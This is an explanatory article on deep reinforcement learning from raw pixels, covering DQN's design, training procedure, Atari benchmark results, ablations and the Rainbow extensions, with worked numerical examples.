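# Training deep reinforcement learning agents from raw pixels: methods, reported results and exposure to attack

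## What it means to learn control from pixels

Deep reinforcement learning from pixels trains a computer program to choose actions based on images. The program, or agent, receives images from a game screen or a camera, chooses actions, and gets back a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Nobody labels the objects in the images or tells the agent which action is right. A neural network (a large adjustable function made of layers of simple arithmetic) must learn from the reward alone what matters in the image and how to respond. In 2013, researchers at the company DeepMind used this approach to train networks of the same design to play seven Atari games, and others have since applied it to three-dimensional worlds and robots. Outsiders can tamper with the images, so security researchers also study these agents.

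### Observation, action, reward

Reinforcement learning runs in a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and the next observation. In an Atari game, the observation is the screen, the action is a joystick position with or without the button pressed, and the reward is the change in score. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions.

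A reward gives the learner less information than it would get in supervised learning, where every input comes with its correct output. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) point out in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the reward is a single number, often zero, and can arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it. In Pong, the score doesn't change while the ball is in flight. When a player wins a point, the learning algorithm has to spread the credit or blame over all the paddle movements that came before.

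What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a point won a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point won immediately.

The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible from then on. An agent that knew every Q-value would have its policy for free, since it could always take the action with the highest one. Q-values obey the Bellman equation:

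Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′, averaged over any randomness in the environment (the E). If moving the paddle up scores nothing immediately but leads to a position worth 0.5, then moving up is worth 0.495 at γ = 0.99.

The equation is also a learning rule. If the values start as arbitrary guesses and the left side is repeatedly replaced with the right side, the guesses converge on the true values. This works when a table holds one entry for each state and action. It fails for images, because an agent rarely sees the same screen twice in a complicated game, and a table provides no way to apply what was learned from one screen to another that looks almost the same. Researchers therefore replace the table with a function that has adjustable weights. Q-learning adjusts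 the weights to move the function's output for (s, a) towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). But this target depends on the same weights, so it shifts as they change.

A second problem is that the state, s, is the full condition of the game, and a screen shows only part of it. For example, a still picture of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving. Mnih and colleagues formally treat the whole history of images and actions as the state, but in practice they give the network a short stack of recent images.

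### Two routes from the screen to the joystick

Until 2013, a person usually wrote code to turn the image into a list of features, and a simple learner calculated a Q-value as a weighted sum of those features. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, built several such systems for the Atari 2600, a home games console from 1977. The simplest subtracts the static background, divides the screen into a grid of 16 × 14 tiles, and records whether each of the console's 128 colours is present in each tile, giving 28,672 yes-or-no features. In Pong, one of these features records whether something of the ball's colour is in a particular tile. A weighted sum of such features cannot represent whether the ball is level with the paddle, so a richer version adds pairs of features (this colour here and that colour there), using only eight colours to keep the number of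 pairs manageable.

Some versions of Pong written for research give the learner just five or six numbers. The natural choices are the ball's position and velocity and the heights of the paddles. With these, the learner doesn't have to work out from pixels where the ball and paddles are or how the ball is moving.

End-to-end training removes the hand-written stage. The network receives the pixels and outputs a Q-value for each action, and the training signal adjusts every layer in between. Networks that process images are usually convolutional. The first layer has a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, such as 8 × 8. The layer places each filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight over it and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch matches the filter's pattern. Repeating this every few pixels across the image produces a map of where the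 pattern occurs. The layer then sets negative values to zero, so that stacked layers can compute more than a single weighted sum of the pixels. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps, so it responds to combinations of patterns over a wider area. The last layers combine all the maps into the Q-values.

Sharing a small filter across the image greatly reduces the number of weights. On a greyscale Atari screen of 160 × 210 pixels, an 8 × 8 filter has 64 weights, whereas a unit connected to every pixel would need 33,600. A filter that responds to the ball in one corner also responds to it everywhere else on the screen. The weights start out random, so no filter is a ball detector at first. Training adjusts the weights only to reduce the error in the predicted return.

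The hand-written stage contributes quite a lot, at least in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. Mnih and colleagues list results for an evolutionary method that other researchers had tried with two kinds of input. It scored 19 when given the locations and types of objects from a hand-engineered detector, and −16 when given a map of the screen in eight colour channels. These are single best games from a method that tends to find one fixed winning sequence, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Even colour channels are a hint, because many Atari games draw each type of object in its own colour, so a separate channel for each colour comes close to a map of the objects.

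### Why people doubted it

The obvious precedent for end-to-end training is a backgammon program. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that estimated the expected outcome of a position and learned by playing both sides. After each move, the algorithm adjusted the weights to bring the previous estimate closer to the new one. In the first experiments, the input was only the number of checkers at each location. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games using handcrafted features. The new network's weights had formed patterns that resembled features a human designer might choose.

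TD-Gammon learned from raw inputs two decades before deep reinforcement learning agents learned from pixels, but it offers only limited support for that approach. The version that became famous also used handcrafted features, which Tesauro took from Neurogammon. These improved play markedly, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Even the "raw" input was much simpler than pixels, since a backgammon board reduces to a couple of hundred numbers that already encode how many pieces stand where.

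Attempts to repeat the backgammon result in chess, Go and checkers were less successful, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. Tesauro gave reasons to think so. Dice lead self-play into a wide variety of positions, help ensure that even random games end, and make the value of a position change smoothly with small changes to the board. Simple rules such as "exposed pieces are bad" are enough to beat a typical human beginner, which gave the network an easy first stage to build on. He guessed that chess and Go would offer no such stage.

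Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, trained a network similar to TD-Gammon's, with 3,980 weights, without reinforcement learning. They added random noise to the current champion's weights, played the mutant against the champion, and moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards those of any mutant that won convincingly. After 100,000 generations, the resulting network won 40% of its games against a moderately good public program. They concluded that Tesauro's learning method had helped but was not essential, and gave much of the credit to self-play and to the game itself. Their network played far below Robertie's level, so the experiment does not show that the two methods work equally well. But it did make TD-Gammon weaker evidence that combining neural networks with reinforcement learning would work on other problems.

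The mathematics was also discouraging, because the target depends on the weights and an update can therefore increase the error it is meant to reduce. For example, a function with one weight, w, might give screen A the value w and the next screen, B, the value 2w. If there is no reward, both true values are zero. If w is positive and γ is 0.99, the target for A is 1.98w, nearly double its current value. An update at A raises w, which raises the target, so repeated updates at A make w grow without limit. Updates at B, where the game ends, would lower w faster than updates at A raise it, but only if the training data contain B about as often as real play does.

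Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, proved a general version of this for linear functions, the weighted sums described above. Learning converges if the algorithm samples states as often as the process itself visits them, and can diverge otherwise. Q-learning can diverge because it learns the value of the best play while the agent, which has to explore, does something else. Networks with several layers had even weaker guarantees, and some were known to diverge. Sarsa is a relative of Q-learning that builds its target from the action the agent takes next instead of the best one. Gordon, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, showed that the weights of a basic form of Sarsa may oscillate forever but stay within bounds. Most of the field settled on linear functions, and Bellemare and colleagues used linear Sarsa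 for their Atari agents.

Training methods for deep networks mostly assume independent examples from a fixed source. Games violate both assumptions, because successive screens are nearly identical and every change in the policy changes which screens come next. In the April 2020 preface to his textbook *Learning to Play*, Plaat also recalls that researchers widely thought neural networks too slow and too inaccurate for games, and that many students who tried them anyway confirmed this in their Master's theses.

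Before 2013, one line of work learned control from images in two stages. In 2010, Sascha Lange and Martin Riedmiller first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. They then gave those numbers to fitted Q-learning, which repeatedly refits a Q-network to all past experience. This handled simple real-world control tasks from purely visual input, but refitting gets slower as the data grow. The autoencoder can also discard details that matter for control, because it is trained only to reproduce pixels. The ball in Pong covers a handful of the 33,600 pixels in a frame, so leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction error, even though the agent can't play without it. Mnih and colleagues expected end-to-end training to do better here because it uses the error in the Q-values to adjust the network's image filters.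 The argument is plausible, but they did not compare the two methods directly.

### Many games, one interface

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) gave researchers a common benchmark for comparing learning methods. It wraps an Atari emulator so that a learning program can use the same interface for every game. Each frame is an image 160 pixels wide and 210 high in 128 colours. There are up to 18 actions: nine joystick positions, each with or without the button. The reward is normally the change in score. The console produces 60 frames a second, and the emulator can run up to a hundred times faster, so an agent can gather a lot of experience quickly.

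Atari Pong is harder than the research versions of Pong. A game can last 10,000 time steps, compared with 200 to 1,000 in those versions. The screen includes the score and the side walls, and the paddle responds so oddly to the joystick that fully predicting its position requires knowing the last 18 actions.

Bellemare and colleagues gave three reasons for using Atari games as a test, which *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) repeats: the games are varied, they are interesting for people to play, and an independent party made them. The third reason matters because earlier competitions mostly used problems that researchers had designed themselves, often with tidy variables such as a robot's location already supplied, whereas Atari's programmers had no learning algorithm in mind. Because dozens of games share one interface, a researcher can also tune a method on a few and then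 run it unchanged on the rest, which makes it much harder to present a program that only plays Pong as a general learner.

Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five games and tested them on fifty others drawn at random. One of their designs, an object detector, did reasonably well on the tuning games but much worse on the unseen ones. Even in Seaquest, a tuning game about a submarine, it put the oxygen bar and a life icon in the same class as the fish.

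The linear agents as a group beat trivial strategies, such as random play or holding down one action for the whole game, in 40 of 55 games. Their best average in Pong was −19, about two points better than random. A search program that could try out moves in a copy of the emulator scored a perfect 21, so the difficulty was in learning to play without such a copy. An agent that read the console's 128 bytes of memory did no better overall than the agents that used the screen, even though that memory stores the position of every object, which suggests that access to the state helps little when a learner cannot decode it.

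Comparing results across games needs a common scale, since a good score is 20 in Pong and tens of thousands in Atlantis. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, give the one that DeepMind used and that became standard, the human-normalised score:

100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Game scores can be normalized so that random play is 0% and a chosen human player is 100%. For Pong, Mnih and colleagues report −20.4 for random play, −3 for a human expert and −19 for linear Sarsa, which puts Sarsa at 8%. Their network, trained end to end, averaged 20, or 232%. The choice of human can change these percentages greatly (in Seaquest, Bellemare's beginner scored 156 and Mnih's expert 28,010), but it doesn't affect the gap in raw Pong scores between −19 and 20.

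## Training a deep Q-network on Atari images

The network that averaged 20 points in Pong was the first version of the deep Q-network, or DQN, which uses a convolutional network to estimate Q-values. In 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues published a larger version with a more stable training procedure in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, and later researchers adopted this version as a standard baseline. The same program, with the same settings, trains a separate network for each game from random weights.

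### Preparing the image

DQN's network never receives the console's colour frames directly, because a short hand-written routine processes them first.

The routine first corrects for flicker. The Atari 2600 can draw only a few moving objects at once, so some games draw certain objects in even frames and the rest in odd ones. A single captured frame may therefore lack an object that the player sees. Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games*, gives the ghosts in Pac-Man as an example. For each pixel, the routine takes the larger of its colour values in the current and previous frames, so a bright object on a dark background appears even if it is in only one of them. A dark object flickering on a bright background would vanish.

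The routine then keeps only the luminance (brightness) of each pixel and shrinks the picture to 84 × 84. This turns 33,600 colour pixels into 7,056 grey ones, which saves computation and memory. But objects of different colours and equal brightness now look the same, and the ball in Pong shrinks to a pixel or two. The earlier linear agents used colour as a strong hint about what each object was, so DQN's task was harder in this respect.

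The 2015 version also squashes the picture slightly, because it shrinks the height by a factor of 2.5 and the width by 1.9. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues avoided this by shrinking the screen to 84 × 110 and cutting out a square that roughly covered the playing area. They needed a square only because their graphics-card code required one. Choosing where to cut takes some knowledge of how Atari games lay out their screens, which the 2015 version does not need.

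Since one image doesn't show which way anything is moving, the network receives the last four in a stack. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), who rebuilt DQN in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, point out that these are the last four frames the agent acted on, not the last four frames of the game, which is easy to get wrong. DQN acts on every fourth frame, so the stack reaches back twelve frames, or a fifth of a second. That is long enough to show speed and direction, but the stack only partly makes up for the missing state because it doesn't show, for example, an enemy that left the screen a second ago. Mnih and colleagues mention that stacks of three or five also work.

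The program holds each chosen action for four frames, so the agent makes 15 decisions a second. Running the emulator takes much less computation than running the network, so skipping frames lets the agent play roughly four times as many games in the same computing time. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues had to use every third frame for Space Invaders, because the lasers blinked at a rate that made them invisible to an agent seeing only every fourth frame. The 2015 version holds actions for four frames in every game, presumably because taking the maximum over two frames catches the lasers.

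### Clipped rewards and lost lives

DQN also clips rewards during training, replacing every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. A single event is worth one point in Pong and hundreds in some other games. Larger rewards produce larger errors in the predicted Q-values and so larger changes to the weights, which means that without clipping, a learning rate that suits one game would be far too high or too low for another. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but after clipping they count the same. The agent therefore learns to score often, which doesn't always lead to a high score. Mnih and colleagues acknowledge that clipping could hurt performance. They test the trained agent on the unclipped game score.

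DQN also reads the number of remaining lives from the emulator and, during training, treats each lost life as the end of the game. This makes the agent learn a larger drop in expected return from losing a life. Suppose the Q-values in Breakout are around 17 while the ball is in play. If the agent misses the ball and the game continues with its remaining lives, a new ball soon appears and the value recovers, so the miss does little more than delay later rewards. If training treats the miss as the end of the game, the return from that point is zero and the agent loses the full 17.

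Roderick and colleagues tested the effect of treating a lost life as the end of the game in Breakout and Seaquest. In Breakout, the agent trained with this trick improved much faster at first, but halfway through training the agent without it had caught up on average, though its scores varied more. In Seaquest, the agent with the trick stayed ahead throughout. They call the trick essential for matching the published results. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for training such agents, also reports gains in some of the simpler games, but the framework leaves the trick off by default. The trick hinders learning in other games, because an agent trained with it can't learn what losing a life actually leads to.

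Mnih and colleagues list the prior knowledge they used for DQN: that the input is visual, the game's score, the number of available actions (but not what each one does) and the life count. They describe the agent as having only the inputs a human player would have. The list is slightly incomplete, because the preparation routine also builds in knowledge of the console's flicker and the assumptions that colour is unnecessary and that a fifth of a second of history and 15 decisions a second are enough. These are facts about the console and about video games in general. None of this knowledge includes where the ball is or that the ball matters, whereas the evolutionary method's hand-engineered detector supplied the location and type of every object.

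### The network, layer by layer

The network has three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. Each unit in a fully connected layer has a weight for every output of the previous layer. The stride is the number of positions a filter moves at each step. An 8-pixel filter moving 4 pixels at a time fits (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20 times across an 84-pixel image, so the first layer produces 20 × 20 maps. The same calculation gives the other sizes. The last column includes one adjustable offset for each filter or unit.

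| Layer | Filters or units | Stride | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | – | – | 84 × 84 × 4 | – |
| Convolution 1 | 32 filters, 8 × 8 | 4 | 20 × 20 × 32 | 8,224 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 filters, 4 × 4 | 2 | 9 × 9 × 64 | 32,832 |
| Convolution 3 | 64 filters, 3 × 3 | 1 | 7 × 7 × 64 | 36,928 |
| Fully connected | 512 units | – | 512 | 1,606,144 |
| Output | 18 units | – | 18 | 9,234 |

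Each filter in the first layer spans all four pictures in the stack, so it has 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 weights and can detect motion. For example, a filter with positive weights on the left side of the oldest picture and on the right side of the newest responds strongly to a bright object moving right.

With 18 actions, the network has 1,693,362 parameters, 95% of them in the first fully connected layer. Each unit in the third convolutional layer receives input from a patch of 36 × 36 pixels, less than half the width of the image. If the ball is on one side of the Pong screen and the paddle is on the other, no convolutional unit receives input from both, so the fully connected layer has to combine the information. That layer has a separate weight for each filter at each of the 49 positions, so it can represent the locations of objects as well as their identities.

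At 32 bits per weight, DQN takes about 7 megabytes, far less than a table of Q-values would. In a 2025 lecture at the University of Alberta, Machado cites an estimate that Breakout alone has between 10⁹ and 10¹¹ possible states, and notes that just listing them at 32 bits each could take 400 gigabytes.

DQN's last layer gives one Q-value for each action, so a single run of the network covers all the valid actions in a game, which number between 4 and 18. Some earlier systems took both the image and an action as input and calculated a single Q-value, so choosing between 18 actions meant running the network 18 times.

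The 2013 network was smaller. It had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 256 units. With 18 possible actions, it had about 680,000 weights.

### Learning from stored play

Training adjusts the weights, written θ, to reduce this loss:

L(θ) = average of [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) ]²

The expression in brackets is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, with γ set to 0.99. Its first part, r + γ · max Q, is the target. θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights, and the average is over examples drawn at random from the agent's past play. DQN uses the older copy and the random sampling to address the instability that had discouraged researchers from using neural networks.

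Training on randomly chosen steps from past play is called experience replay, a technique Long-Ji Lin had used in the early 1990s. After each step, the program stores the stack of pictures, the action, the reward, the next stack, and whether the game ended. The memory holds the most recent million steps, about 18 hours of play. To update the network, the program draws 32 of these steps at random.

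Training on random samples from the replay memory has three benefits. First, each sample covers many games and situations. Successive steps of a game are nearly identical, so an update on the last 32 steps would adjust the network to one moment of one game. Second, sampling reuses data. The network trains on 32 examples for every four new steps, so it sees each step about eight times on average. Third, sampling weakens a feedback loop. If the agent currently tends to move left, its new experience comes mostly from the left side of the screen, and a network trained only on that experience could change its behavior abruptly. Samples from the memory also include steps the agent took under many earlier policies.

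Learning from old play requires an algorithm that can learn from actions the current policy would not take. Q-learning can do this because its target uses the best next action, regardless of what the agent did. Sarsa's target uses the next action the agent took, which in an old example is one that an older policy chose. DQN therefore relies on Q-learning's ability to learn from another policy's actions, but that ability also removes Q-learning's guarantee of convergence.

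The program is also equally likely to replay any stored step, whether or not the agent scored in it, and new steps replace the oldest ones regardless of how useful those are for learning. Mnih and colleagues suggest favouring the steps from which the network can learn the most. Researchers later developed this and other refinements, and *Rainbow* (2017) combined six of them in one agent.

DQN calculates its training targets with an older copy of the network's weights, called the target network. Without this copy, an update that raises one Q-value tends to raise its target too. DQN replaces the copy only occasionally, so the weights used to calculate the targets stay fixed for thousands of updates.

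The two-screen example from the last section shows what the target network and replay each contribute. Screen A has the value w, the next screen B has the value 2w, and there is no reward, so w should be zero. Suppose w starts at 1 and the program updates only at A. With a frozen copy of the network, the target stays at 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, and w settles there. When the program refreshes the copy, the target becomes 3.92 and w climbs again. The target network makes w grow in steps instead of continuously, but w still grows without limit. Suppose the program also draws A and B equally often from memory. B is the end of the game, so its target is 0, and the value of w that best fits both targets is 0.396. After the next refresh it is 0.157, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. In a real game nobody can check that the memory holds the right mixture, so this example doesn't prove that DQN converges.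 Mnih and colleagues report that they had no trouble with divergence in 2013, when they used replay without a separate target network.

The agent also has to try actions that look bad, in case its estimates are wrong. DQN uses the ε-greedy rule, which picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest Q-value. Training starts at ε = 1, when every action is random, and lowers ε steadily to 0.1 over the first million frames. After that, one action in ten is random until training ends.

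Put together, each step of training runs as follows:

1. Choose an action by the ε-greedy rule and hold it for four frames.
2. Clip the reward, prepare the new picture and store the step in memory.
3. After every fourth step, draw 32 stored steps at random, calculate their targets with the target network, and adjust the weights.
4. After every 10,000 updates, copy the current weights into the target network.

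The agent takes 50,000 random steps before learning begins, so that the replay memory has experience to sample. The original settings are quoted in *Deep Q-Learning (DQN)*, a documentation page for CleanRL, a collection of open-source reinforcement learning programs. They include a learning rate of 0.00025 and an interval of 10,000 for refreshing the target network. Mnih and colleagues give this interval in updates in their description but in steps in their pseudocode, and there are four steps to each update.

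They chose all these values by an informal search on five games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider) and used the same values for the other games. A systematic search would have taken too much computation, though they think it might have found better values.

### One update in numbers

An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supplies convenient numbers for a single update. Say that the agent is playing Breakout and the ball has just broken a brick, so the reward is 1. The target network gives the best action on the next screen a value of 5. The target is then

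1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95

The current network gave the action a value of 4.2, so the error is 5.95 − 4.2 = 1.75. DQN limits errors to between −1 and 1, so it treats this one as 1. The limit prevents a few large errors from dominating an update.

The program then works out the prediction's sensitivity to each weight, meaning how much the predicted value would rise for a small increase in that weight. The simplest form of the method changes each weight by the learning rate times the error times the sensitivity. For a weight with a sensitivity of 2, the change is 0.00025 × 1 × 2 = 0.0005. DQN uses a variant called RMSProp, which also divides by the typical size of recent changes to that weight so that no weight moves much faster than the others. The prediction rises only slightly from 4.2 towards 5.95, because the other 31 examples affect the same weights and the target is only an estimate.

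If the agent had instead lost a life, the reward would be 0 and the target would include no value for the next screen. The target would therefore be 0 and the error −4.2, which DQN clips to −1.

The update uses only the output for the action the agent took. The other 17 outputs also change, because they share the earlier layers, and nothing guarantees that they move closer to the true values. Roderick and colleagues give an example of how this can make play worse even as the predictions improve. The true values of two actions are 2 and 3, and the network estimates 0 and 1. Both estimates are too low, but the agent still picks the right action. After more training, the estimates are 2 and 1. The total squared error has fallen from 8 to 4, but the agent now picks the wrong action.

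Differences between Q-values are often small, because each action lasts only a fifteenth of a second and rarely matters much. These small differences make scores fluctuate during training and also make the agent more vulnerable to attacks that alter the image. Roderick and colleagues describe Breakout agents that averaged over 400 points, then only about 200 after much more training. The usual remedy, which they took from Mnih and colleagues, is to test the network at regular intervals and keep the weights that scored best.

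### Results in 2013 and 2015

In 2013, Mnih and colleagues tested DQN on seven games. The "best linear agent" is the better of two earlier methods that learned weighted sums of hand-designed features. The last column gives DQN's human-normalised score.

| Game | Random play | Best linear agent | DQN | Human expert | DQN, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
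| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

DQN beat the linear agents on all seven games and the human expert on three. Mnih and colleagues claim a win over all earlier methods on six games. The exception is Space Invaders, where the evolutionary method with hand-engineered object detection reached 1,720, against 1,075 for DQN's best single game. Against the expert, DQN did best in games where quick reactions matter most. It scored far below the expert in Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which Mnih and colleagues attribute to the need for a strategy that extends over a long time.

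The 2015 test covered all 49 games for which comparable results from earlier methods existed. DQN beat the best earlier reinforcement learning method on 43 of them. On 29, it scored more than 75% of what a professional games tester achieved after about two hours' practice. Mnih and colleagues chose that threshold themselves and described performance above it as "comparable" to the human's. DQN's biggest leads over the tester were in Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout.

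Scores also rose on some of the original games, from 168 to 401 on Breakout, from 1,705 to 5,286 on Seaquest and from 4,092 to 6,846 on Beam Rider, but fell slightly on Pong, from 20 to 18.9. The 2015 agent had a bigger network, a target network and different image preparation, and the two papers used different test procedures, so it is unclear from these scores which change helped most.

Others have reproduced these scores reasonably well. Roderick and colleagues got 19.7 in Pong, 339 in Breakout and 6,309 in Seaquest. CleanRL reports 20 in Pong, 367 in Breakout and 6,673 in Beam Rider after a fifth as much training, with a different optimiser and several other changed settings. The original settings were therefore some way from the most efficient.

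### Frames and steps

Mnih and colleagues use the word "frame" loosely in their 2015 paper, which matters when comparing how much training different agents received. They write that they trained for 50 million frames, "around 38 days of game experience". At 60 frames a second, 50 million frames last less than 10 days, and 38 days would take about 200 million. The two figures agree only if the 50 million are agent steps, each lasting four frames.

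Both groups that rebuilt DQN took its training length to be 50 million steps of four frames each, or 200 million frames. Roderick and colleagues trained for that long, and CleanRL cites the original source code for the figure. Parr's lecture still gives the length as 50 million frames, which is a quarter of the experience DQN used.

The million "frames" in the replay memory must also be steps, since the program stores one entry per step. The unit is less clear for the million frames over which ε falls. CleanRL treats them as emulator frames, or 250,000 steps, but a consistent reading of the paper would make them steps too. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues trained for 10 million frames but reported no playing time that could show whether these were steps or emulator frames.

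DQN learns slowly. It trained on 38 days of continuous play, over 450 times the human tester's two hours of practice, although the tester also had a lifetime of experience with moving objects. Training takes less computing time than this because the emulator runs faster than normal game speed. On Roderick and colleagues' machine, the original program took ten and a half days per game and their own version took about three.

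### Taking DQN apart

To find out which parts mattered, Mnih and colleagues trained DQN with and without replay and with and without the target network. In another test, they kept both but replaced the convolutional network with a single linear layer. They ran these tests on five games, only three of which (Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders) were among those they had used to tune the settings. They trained each agent for a fifth of the usual length at three different learning rates and reported the highest average score. Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6*, reproduces the results:

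| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both | Linear layer with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 | 3 |
| Enduro | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 | 62 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 | 2,345 |
| Seaquest | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 | 656 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 | 301 |

Replay makes the biggest difference in most games. Without it, the score in Breakout falls from 317 to 10, and Kumaran and Hassabis single out its removal as severely reducing performance. Seaquest is an exception, where the agent does slightly worse without the target network (823) than without replay (1,003). The target network also adds a great deal in River Raid, so it is more than a minor refinement of replay.

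Brunskill's slides conclude that a deep network on its own sometimes does worse than a linear one, as in Seaquest, where the deep network scores 275 and the linear one 656. The comparison isn't fair, because the linear agent had replay and a target network and the deep one had neither. When the convolutional network has both, it scores at least three times as high as the linear agent in every game. The high scores depend on combining a deep network with these stabilising techniques. In Breakout, replay and a target network do little for a linear layer, and a convolutional network without them does no better.

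These figures probably exaggerate some of the differences. Mnih and colleagues chose the settings for the complete system, which may have put the reduced versions at a disadvantage, and reporting the highest average score favours agents whose scores vary widely. Neither problem could plausibly explain a gap as large as the one between 10 and 317.

### From Pong to Montezuma's Revenge

The Q-values in Pong show what the network has learned to extract from the pixels. Mnih and colleagues report values of about 0.7 for every action as the ball approaches, roughly the value of a point sure to be won 35 steps away. A moment later, when the paddle has to move up to meet the ball, the value of "up" stays high and the value of "down" drops to −0.9, because moving down would now lose the point. The network must combine the positions of the ball and paddle to produce that difference.

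Breakout needs more foresight. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and the best strategy is to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball gets behind the wall and destroys many bricks while the player does nothing. DQN learned this strategy. Its predicted value is about 17 while the agent is clearing the lowest bricks, about 21 when it is close to breaking through, and over 23 once the ball is behind the wall. With clipped rewards, breaking a brick every six steps forever would have a value of about 17, and breaking one every four or five steps would have a value between 20 and 25, so the rising predictions are consistent with breaking bricks more often.

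The agent probably learned to keep the ball in play first, then sometimes opened a gap by accident. The screens with the ball behind the wall acquired high values, and repeated updates passed those values back to the screens that led there. DQN doesn't simulate future moves, even though the resulting behaviour can look like planning. Roderick and colleagues explain that tunnelling is difficult to learn even this way, because every bounce breaks a brick wherever the ball goes, so the direction doesn't affect the immediate reward. Learning to aim at the side depends on small differences between Q-values, which errors in the network can easily obscure. Frequent rewards help by giving the agent plenty to learn from before it discovers the tunnel.

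In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground maze and earns no reward until taking a key. To reach it, the player has to climb down ladders, cross a gap, get past a rolling skull and climb up again, and loses a life after a fall or a collision. Relative to the human tester, DQN did worse in this game than in any of the other 48.

Until the agent reaches the key, every reward in its memory is zero. The targets are then just discounted copies of the network's own estimates, and replaying them doesn't teach it where to go. The agent depends on random actions to find the key. If success took ten particular choices in a row, each out of 18 actions, random play would manage it about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. Several joystick positions often have the same effect, which improves the odds, but the route to the key takes many more than ten decisions. Even a lucky success would have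 little effect at first, since a reward 300 steps away, or 20 seconds of play, is discounted to about 5% of its value at γ = 0.99.

Mnih and colleagues describe this as a failure of long-term planning. Exploration seems the more basic problem, because an agent can't plan a route to a reward it has never found.

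## Choosing an algorithm when simulated play is cheap

A researcher with enough processors can run many copies of an Atari emulator at once. Most agents in this section trained on 200 million frames per game, as DQN did, and a few trained on billions. More play alone was not enough in some games, because they almost never reward an agent that explores at random.

### Six changes to DQN

DeepMind's Rainbow agent keeps DQN's basic design and adds six changes that other researchers had already tried separately.

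Double Q-learning reduces a bias in DQN's targets. If two actions are both worth 1 and the network estimates them at 1.3 and 0.7, the errors cancel on average. But the target uses the maximum, 1.3, and later updates pass the overestimate back to the value estimates for earlier screens. In double Q-learning, the current network chooses the best next action, and the target network, an older copy of the current network, supplies that action's value. The older copy is less likely to overestimate the same action by chance.

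Prioritised replay samples steps more often when the network predicts them badly. The probability of sampling a step is proportional to |error|^ω, where the error is from the last time the network trained on that step. At Rainbow's setting of ω = 0.5, a step with an error of 4 is sampled twice as often as one with an error of 1. New steps start with the highest priority. One drawback is that steps with random outcomes keep producing large errors, so they are sampled often even when the network has nothing left to learn from them.

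A dueling network splits its final layers into two streams. One estimates the value of the screen, V, and the other estimates the advantage of each action, A:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − average of A over all actions

If a screen's value V is 10 and three actions have advantages of 1, 0 and −1, their Q-values are 11, 10 and 9. An update that raises V raises all three Q-values, so the network doesn't have to learn the screen's value separately for each action.

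Multi-step targets add up several real rewards before relying on an estimate. Rainbow uses three:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³ · max over a′ of Q(s₃, a′)

A reward now takes one update instead of three to affect the value of a screen three steps earlier. But r₁ and r₂ depend on actions that an older policy may have chosen, so a longer target isn't always better. DeepMind's researchers tried one, three and five steps, and three gave the best final results.

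Distributional learning predicts how likely each possible return is. For every action, Rainbow's network outputs a probability for each of 51 returns, evenly spaced from −10 to 10. A guaranteed return of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10 have the same average, but the network can represent them as different distributions. Rainbow still picks the action with the highest average return.

Finally, noisy networks replace the ε-greedy rule with random noise added to the weights of the fully connected layers, and they learn how strong the noise should be. The noise can fade on familiar screens and stay strong on unfamiliar ones, whereas ε-greedy takes random actions equally often on both.

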